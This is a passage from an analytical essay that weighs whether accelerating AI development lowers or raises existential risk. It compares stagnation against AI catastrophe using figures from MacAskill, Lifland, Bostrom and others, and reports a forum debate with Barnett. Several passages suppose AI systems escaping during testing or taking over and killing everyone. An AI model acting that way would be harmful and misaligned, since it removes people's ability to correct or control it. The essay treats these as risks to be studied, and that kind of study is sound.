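Delay could let a less careful rival overtake the leading country, so whether it is a mistake depends on how much it lowers the risk from the leader's AI. Suppose the leader's AI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 60 percent chance. If a year of delay lowers the leader's risk to 25 percent, the delay is worthwhile unless it gives the rival more than about a 71 percent chance of building the AI first. If the delay lowers the leader's risk only to 49 percent, about a 9 percent chance of being overtaken is enough to cancel the benefit.

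Companies also race each other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if general AI arrives. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. The economists find that mergers, limits on resources, and ways for companies to commit to caution can sometimes help.

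*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of catastrophe won't slow such a race. If a catastrophe would hurt a company equally whoever launched first, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when the company chooses to launch. But this doesn't hold if the company can make a catastrophe less likely by holding back. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two companies can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Slowing down together is harder if they can hide their progress from each other.

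Racing may also be a mistake for the country that does it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, that speed sacrifices safety, and that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. If so, a country that slowed down would lose less of its lead than if its rivals kept the same pace whatever it did.

### Unused computing power

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, which could make progress more abrupt when the pause ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for a year returns with four times the computing power, so its research resumes at twice the speed. Bostrom warns that this could be riskier than steady progress, because society would also have had less practice living with weaker systems. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more organisations build superintelligence, including some that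 can't afford a safety team.

A pause can lower the total risk even if progress is faster afterwards. Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, because the company spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. This assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the monthly step hazard. If the hazard rises by more than that, as in some of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's cases, the pause could raise the total risk.

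Regulators could prevent the jump by limiting capability research after the pause as well. Under Gan's safest rule, the company resumes at its original speed and uses the extra computing power for safety. But regulators would have to enforce this long after the pause ended, and inspectors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research.

### Pausing too early

A pause can also come too soon to be useful. Bostrom points out that if people decide an early pause was pointless, they may refuse to pause again when it would help more. Researchers might also learn more from stronger models, and lessons from weak models might not apply to strong ones.

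Gan tests this by placing a twelve-month pause at different points in the 18 months of development. During the pause, the company moves computing power from capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe, pause at once | Chance of catastrophe, pause at the best time |
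|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models helps noticeably only in the last case, where it helps by just 3 percentage points. Pausing too late is a bigger danger in this scenario. Three-quarters of the risk from going at full speed falls in the last three months. By about month 16 or 17, the current model is so dangerous that pausing with it adds more risk than the research removes.

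Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the optimistic assumption, made in his main model, that a finished system poses no danger until its developers release it. If the system could escape or do serious damage during testing, the developers would need to do more of the safety research before building it.

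## Combining the estimates: when acceleration is good and when it is bad

Whether accelerating AI makes civilisation safer depends on how much it changes each danger and how much of the future each danger would destroy. Acceleration is good on balance if

fall in the chance of stagnation × loss from stagnation + other risk avoided > rise in the chance of AI catastrophe × loss from AI catastrophe

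Both changes in probability are in percentage points, and both losses are shares of the value that the future would otherwise have.

- **Fall in the chance of stagnation:** how much less likely stagnation becomes because AI arrives sooner.
- **Loss from stagnation:** if stagnation ends and civilisation fully recovers, this is roughly the chance that civilisation perishes first. If stagnation never ends, the loss may be nearly everything.
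- **Other risk avoided:** the existential risk from wars, pandemics and so on in the years that acceleration saves, if AI ends those dangers.
- **Rise in the chance of AI catastrophe:** how much more likely AI takeover or extinction becomes.
- **Loss from AI catastrophe:** 100 percent if nothing of value survives, and less if AI systems carry on a civilisation that is worth something.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures these losses by drawing the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the loss from a catastrophe is the area it removes. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, each equally good, extinction after the first thousand would remove 99.9 percent of the area.

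Suppose acceleration makes stagnation 2 percentage points less likely, stagnation would reduce the value of the future by 10 percent, and AI's earlier arrival lowers other risks by 0.1 points. The gain is 10 percent of 2 points, plus 0.1, or 0.3 points in total. If an AI catastrophe would destroy everything, acceleration is good as long as it raises the chance of such a catastrophe by less than 0.3 points.

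### MacAskill's and Lifland's figures

The following calculations use published numbers to illustrate the rule, though neither MacAskill nor Lifland published them in this form. MacAskill's end notes to What We Owe The Future imply that dangers other than AI takeover have a yearly chance of between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of ending civilisation this century. Take the top of that range, and his example of a stagnation with a 90 percent chance of lasting 200 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting 10,000. The loss from stagnation is then

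0.9 × (1 − 0.9999^200) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9999^10,000) = 0.081

or about 8 percent of the future. More than three-quarters of this loss comes from the one case in ten that lasts 10,000 years.

Suppose acceleration makes stagnation less likely and AI takeover more likely by the same proportion, such as a tenth. Leaving other risks aside, we then only need to compare the probability of each danger multiplied by its loss. The table assumes that AI takeover destroys everything. For Lifland, it uses the distribution of stagnation lengths from the earlier comparison, which averages 600 years.

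| Whose figures | Yearly extinction hazard | Loss from stagnation | Stagnation, probability × loss | AI takeover, probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2022 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| MacAskill, 2022 | 0.01% | 8.1% | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| MacAskill, 2022 | 0.1% | 26% | 0.092 | 0.03 |
| Lifland, 2022 | 0.001% | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| Lifland, 2022 | 0.01% | 5.2% | 0.003 | 0.35 |
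| Lifland, 2022 | 0.1% | 35% | 0.017 | 0.35 |

With MacAskill's figures, the two dangers nearly balance at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. At the lowest hazard in his range, AI takeover is more than seven times as important as stagnation, so acceleration is bad. Acceleration looks good only at hazards above his range, such as the 0.1 percent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

On Lifland's figures, acceleration would not be good at any hazard rate. Even if stagnation destroyed the whole future, the expected loss from stagnation would be 5 percent of the future's value, a seventh of the 35 percent expected loss from AI.

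MacAskill's newer estimates also weigh against acceleration. His 2025 range for AI is 1 to 10 percent, and the inferred figure for stagnation is 10 percent. With a hazard of 0.01 percent, the result is 0.008 for stagnation, compared with 0.01 to 0.10 for AI.

The hazard in a stagnant world might differ from today's. MacAskill expects most of the risk this century to come from engineered pathogens, automated weapons and technology that nobody has invented yet. People in a stagnant world would invent few new weapons, though more of them might learn to make existing ones.

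Civilisation could also collapse and never recover. MacAskill gives about a 1 percent chance this century to a disaster that sends the world back to preindustrial technology. He puts the chance of recovery at 95 percent or more, but below 90 percent if people had used up the easily reached fossil fuels, as they might during a long stagnation. Failed recoveries would then add at least 0.001 percent a year to the hazard, unless his range already includes them. That would double the hazard at the bottom of the range and raise the figure for stagnation from 0.004 to about 0.008, which is still only a quarter of the figure for AI takeover.

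### A two-year acceleration

Acceleration need not change both risks by the same proportion. On MacAskill's figures, making stagnation a tenth less likely would require lowering its probability by 3.5 percentage points. A two-year acceleration lowers it by far less. In the earlier example with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a lasting stop, the acceleration reduces the chance of losing AI by 0.39 points. Stagnation follows in only some of those cases, so its probability falls by 0.20 points using MacAskill's inferred 52 percent chance of stagnation without AI, or by 0.10 points using Lifland's 25 percent.

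If the stop would have been permanent, it would also have prevented any AI catastrophe. MacAskill's figures imply that AI leads to takeover about 9 percent of the time, so making AI 0.39 points more likely to arrive adds 0.03 points of takeover risk, even if developing AI faster doesn't make it more dangerous. Lifland's figures imply 44 percent, which adds 0.17 points. If the stop would have been temporary, people would probably have built AI afterward and faced the danger then, so most of this added risk disappears.

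The break-even rise is the most that haste can add to AI risk before acceleration becomes harmful. For permanent stagnation on MacAskill's figures, with other dangers at 0.01 percent a year, the calculation in percentage points is

0.20 (stagnation avoided) + 0.02 (other risk avoided) − 0.03 (AI catastrophes that a permanent stop would have prevented) = about 0.18

The next table gives the break-even for other cases, assuming that permanent stagnation and AI takeover each destroy the whole future and that controlled AI ends all other existential dangers.

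| Stagnation | Yearly hazard from other dangers | Break-even rise, MacAskill's figures (points) | Break-even rise, Lifland's figures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Permanent | 0.01% | 0.18 | Below zero |
| Temporary | 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Permanent | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.04 |

"Below zero" means that acceleration is bad even if building AI faster doesn't make it more dangerous. On Lifland's figures, there would be a 25 percent chance of stagnation if the world permanently gave up AI and a 44 percent chance of AI takeover if the world built it. Someone with those beliefs shouldn't oppose a permanent ban, even if they think endless stagnation is as bad as extinction.

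The next table shows how much risk haste adds by taking away two years of safety research.

| Fall in AI risk from each year of safety research | Risk added by losing two years, starting at 9% (points) | Risk added by losing two years, starting at 44% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of its current value | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1% of its current value | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 10% of its current value | 2.1 | 10.3 |

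If research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, acceleration is bad in every case above. If it lowers the risk by only 0.1 percent a year, acceleration is good in every case on MacAskill's figures, but in only one case on Lifland's. At 1 percent a year on MacAskill's figures, the benefit and harm of acceleration almost exactly balance for permanent stagnation at the lower hazard, but acceleration is clearly bad if the stagnation would be temporary. Published guesses about safety research mostly imply that an extra year removes more than 1 percent of the risk, but nobody has measured this.

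The break-even also depends heavily on the chance of a lasting stop. If that chance is 1 percent a year instead of 0.2, the break-even rises from 0.18 points to about 0.7. If it is 0.04 percent a year, the break-even falls to about 0.05 points.

At the higher hazard, a two-year acceleration helps more by avoiding other risks than by avoiding temporary stagnation. On MacAskill's figures, the other risks account for 0.18 of the 0.23 points. But this benefit exists only if AI ends those risks. Several speakers in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, claim that AI could identify or neutralise threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. They conclude that AI is more likely to prevent humanity's self-destruction than to cause it. This doesn't follow, because AI might be able to stop a pandemic and still be more dangerous than the pandemic.

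*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives only about even odds that faster science can reduce existential risk. Applying the same odds to AI would halve the 0.18 points. The paper also recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, because it finds only weak evidence that faster science makes extinction meaningfully more likely. That advice is hard to apply to AI, because accelerating AI may itself reduce the time for safety research. McAleese makes the same objection to building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies.

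### Is permanent stagnation as bad as extinction?

The break-even figures for permanent stagnation assume that it would destroy all of the future's value. That assumption needs an argument, because a stagnant civilisation would still contain billions of people, many of them living good lives.

The usual argument is about how long civilisation would last and how many people would live. MacAskill uses a cautious estimate that Earth will stay habitable for people for about 500 million years. With a 0.01 percent chance of ending each year, a stagnant civilisation would last 10,000 years on average, or 0.002 percent of that period. If an advanced civilisation would have survived until Earth became uninhabitable, stagnation would be nearly as great a loss as immediate extinction.

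Like much of the case for faster growth, this argument relies on the time of perils hypothesis. If an advanced civilisation also faced a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, stagnation would not shorten the future, and people would miss out only on improvements in their lives.

The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects to the ranking itself. It describes a peaceful paradise that lasts hundreds of millions of years in balance with nature, and criticises longtermists because they would judge it as bad as a nuclear war for never advancing. Such a civilisation would use most of Earth's habitable future, so the loss is small if we count only life on Earth, and enormous only if we also count the people who might have lived around other stars.

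The example also leaves out most of the danger. At a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of lasting even 100,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. A society would have to permanently get rid of its most dangerous weapons to last as long as The New Republic imagines. Still, people can reasonably think that a long and happy future would keep much of what matters, even if it were stagnant. If permanent stagnation destroys half the future's value instead of all of it, the break-even on MacAskill's figures falls from 0.18 to 0.08 points.

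The test also assigns a single value to survival without stagnation. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions a similar assumption, which it calls Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or worth some specific very large amount. MacAskill thinks the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 percent of the value of the best future people could achieve. Ord gives about even odds of coming close to the best future if humanity avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries, and Lifland gives about 15 percent.

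These disagreements don't change the test if acceleration affects only the chance of survival. If the future we survive to see is worth only 1 percent of the best one, both losses are a hundred times smaller and their ratio stays the same. But acceleration could also make the surviving future better or worse. Suppose having two fewer years to prepare laws and institutions makes that future 1 percent less valuable. That loss would be about as large as the loss from one percentage point of extinction risk, which is more than five times the break-even of 0.18 points.

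In one of MacAskill's illustrations, humanity has a 99 percent chance of survival but achieves only 1 percent of the possible value if it survives. The risk of not surviving reduces the expected value of the future by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 of the value of the best future, while the poor quality of the surviving future reduces it by 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The second loss is almost 10,000 times as large. If those numbers are anywhere near right, the effect of acceleration on who governs, and with what values, could matter more than everything in the break-even table.

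### Would a civilisation run by AI have value?

An AI takeover may not destroy all the value of the future either, if the civilisation that AI systems carry on is worth something. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland doubts that it would be, reasoning that pursuing most of the very many possible aims would leave almost nothing people care about.

The break-even depends heavily on how much an AI civilisation would be worth. If it would be worth half as much as a human one, the break-even for permanent stagnation on MacAskill's figures rises from 0.18 to 0.40 points. If it would be as bad as a human civilisation would be good, for example because it contained vast suffering, the break-even falls to 0.07 points.

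In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls AI takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave nobody to settle the stars. He considers such a takeover an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not for the cosmic future. He also rejects the worry that AI systems would lack consciousness, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should have moral value.

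If Barnett is right, extinction during stagnation is worse than AI takeover, because a pandemic in a world without advanced AI would leave neither people nor machines to carry on. This would make the case for acceleration much stronger. But Toby Tremlett replies in the comments that AI could also help someone make a biological weapon before AI systems can maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop running too.

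Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, doubts that AI minds would resemble ours closely enough to build a civilisation. They might have only brief experiences that end with each task, or feel mostly pain. Minds like these could exist in great numbers without creating a future that most people would consider good.

A third commenter, Denkenberger, argues that Barnett's conclusion requires the AI future and the human future to have almost exactly the same value. If a future of 10^23 lives were even a billionth better under human control, the difference would be worth 10^14 lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it for what is, by astronomical standards, a very short time. Denkenberger replies that the stakes stay astronomical unless the eventual loss of control is certain. If the 10^23 lives would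 have value only under human control, a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently would also be worth 10^14 lives.

Denkenberger's arithmetic is right, given those assumptions, but nobody can estimate a chance that small or say whether a two-year acceleration would raise or lower it. Barnett's answer is more useful as a reason to ask how long a safety measure would keep working. Two extra years of research could change the whole future if they produced a lasting method of controlling AI, but they would be worth much less if they only postponed a takeover by two years.

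### How much does delay itself cost?

The test does not count reaching a good future sooner as a benefit. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) explains why someone who cares about the total number of good lives can leave this out. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the galaxies around ours, contains about 10^13 stars, and that each could support about 10^10 people. Every second of delay in settling them then loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the settlers were digital minds, he estimates the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

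Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than making the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same calculation, a two-year delay is as bad as adding 0.0000002 percentage points of existential risk, far less than any break-even above. Even 10,000 years of stagnation would take up only 0.001 percent of a billion-year future. The danger is that civilisation could perish during the stagnation, which has a 63 percent chance of happening at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year.

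Toby Ord's essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) shows that bringing progress forward might not be good even if it doesn't change the risk. Suppose humanity lasts a hundred years, life gets steadily better, from a value of 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, and all progress is then moved forward by a year. If an asteroid will end civilisation on a fixed date, people skip the year worth 1 and gain an extra year worth about 10. But if progress itself leads to a fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip the year worth 1 and gain nothing in return.

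Ord compares this to an album on which every song is better than the last. Someone who skips an early song gets to the best ones sooner, but hears one fewer song. He doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't arguing against progress. He says economists can't show that faster progress is good from its past benefits alone, because they can't tell from those benefits whether progress also brings the end closer.

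His argument hardly affects the worry about stagnation. He allows that progress may be better than stasis, and worth protecting if it is fragile, even if it eventually leads to humanity's end. MacAskill worries that it is fragile. And if AI would destroy civilisation whenever it arrived, we would lose two years of life as it is now by getting it two years sooner, which is tiny compared with a change in whether AI destroys civilisation at all.

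An answer in the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* cites Aschenbrenner's argument that growth can shorten a dangerous period. Ord would be delighted if someone could show that progress makes the future longer, but he considers this a separate argument from the usual one, that progress makes lives better.

Ord also thinks advancing certain kinds of progress could be good even if advancing all of them were bad, and he suggests moral and institutional progress as candidates. But the remaining kinds would then be worse than average to advance, and he suspects they might include some technological and economic progress.

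### Counting only people alive today

Delay matters much more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, a view Bostrom discussed in 2003. If nobody alive today would live to enjoy the settlement of space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to other great tragedies such as poverty and disease. If new medicine might let some people alive today live for an extremely long time, they have far more to lose, both from extinction and from dying before the medicine arrives. Someone who holds this view would then have to balance speed against safety, whereas someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety.

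Barnett favours acceleration largely because he expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI could have saved might die in that decade.

Accelerating AI can be good or bad by a simple count of deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion. If AI could prevent nearly all those deaths, a year of delay would lose as many lives as a 0.8-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. Delaying AI by one year to reduce that risk by ten points would then be a very good trade, but delaying it by ten years to reduce the risk by one point would be a bad one. The yearly loss is higher in Bostrom's 2026 model of launch dates, at about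 2.5 percent.

By the death count, a two-year acceleration breaks even if it adds about 1.6 percentage points to the risk from AI, nearly nine times the 0.18 for permanent stagnation. Acceleration can still add more risk than that. If the risk from AI is 9 percent and research lowers it by a tenth each year, losing two years of research adds 2.1 points, which is above the break-even. If research lowers it by only a hundredth each year, the loss adds 0.18 points and acceleration is easily worthwhile. At a risk of 44 percent, losing two years adds 10.3 points at the faster rate of research progress and 0.89 at the slower one. Bostrom's higher death rate would raise the break-even to about 5 points, still well below 10.3.

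Barnett recognises that the answer depends on such numbers. He supports acceleration because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. Vasco Grilo, a commenter who broadly agrees with him, puts the chance of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million. Anyone with an estimate that low has little reason to delay, even if they care about future generations, whereas someone who accepts Lifland's 44 percent could want to wait even if they care only about people alive today.

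The death count may overstate how much AI can improve health. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, points out that drug development takes many years for reasons other than a shortage of ideas, and that people already ignore good advice about smoking, alcohol and weight. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the two-year break-even would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 points. Slow approval is a weaker objection than it seems, because if new drugs reach patients ten years after AI arrives, delaying AI by two years still delays the drugs by two years.

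Another commenter suggests speeding up specialised medical AI while slowing down the general systems that people fear. Barnett doubts that this would bring most of the benefits. In his example, more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium production. He expects general AI agents to help most because they could do many kinds of work across the economy.

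Barnett's argument that nobody can predict the distant future is a strong objection to any precise estimate of how long stagnation would last, including the estimates used here. It is a weaker objection to avoiding extinction, because we can know that an extinct species won't have descendants without forecasting the next billion years. Guthmann similarly argues that an observer five million years ago could not have predicted modern cities but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees.

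Barnett also argues that technologies become safer mainly through use. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics improved because people observed failures and fixed them, and he thinks a pause would interrupt the same process for AI. He adds that current models mostly behave well and that he sees no evidence that this is deception. But a successful AI takeover, unlike a plane crash, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. The commenter titotal agrees that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but points out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. If people learn mainly from experience with AI, they may need more time with each system before the next one arrives.
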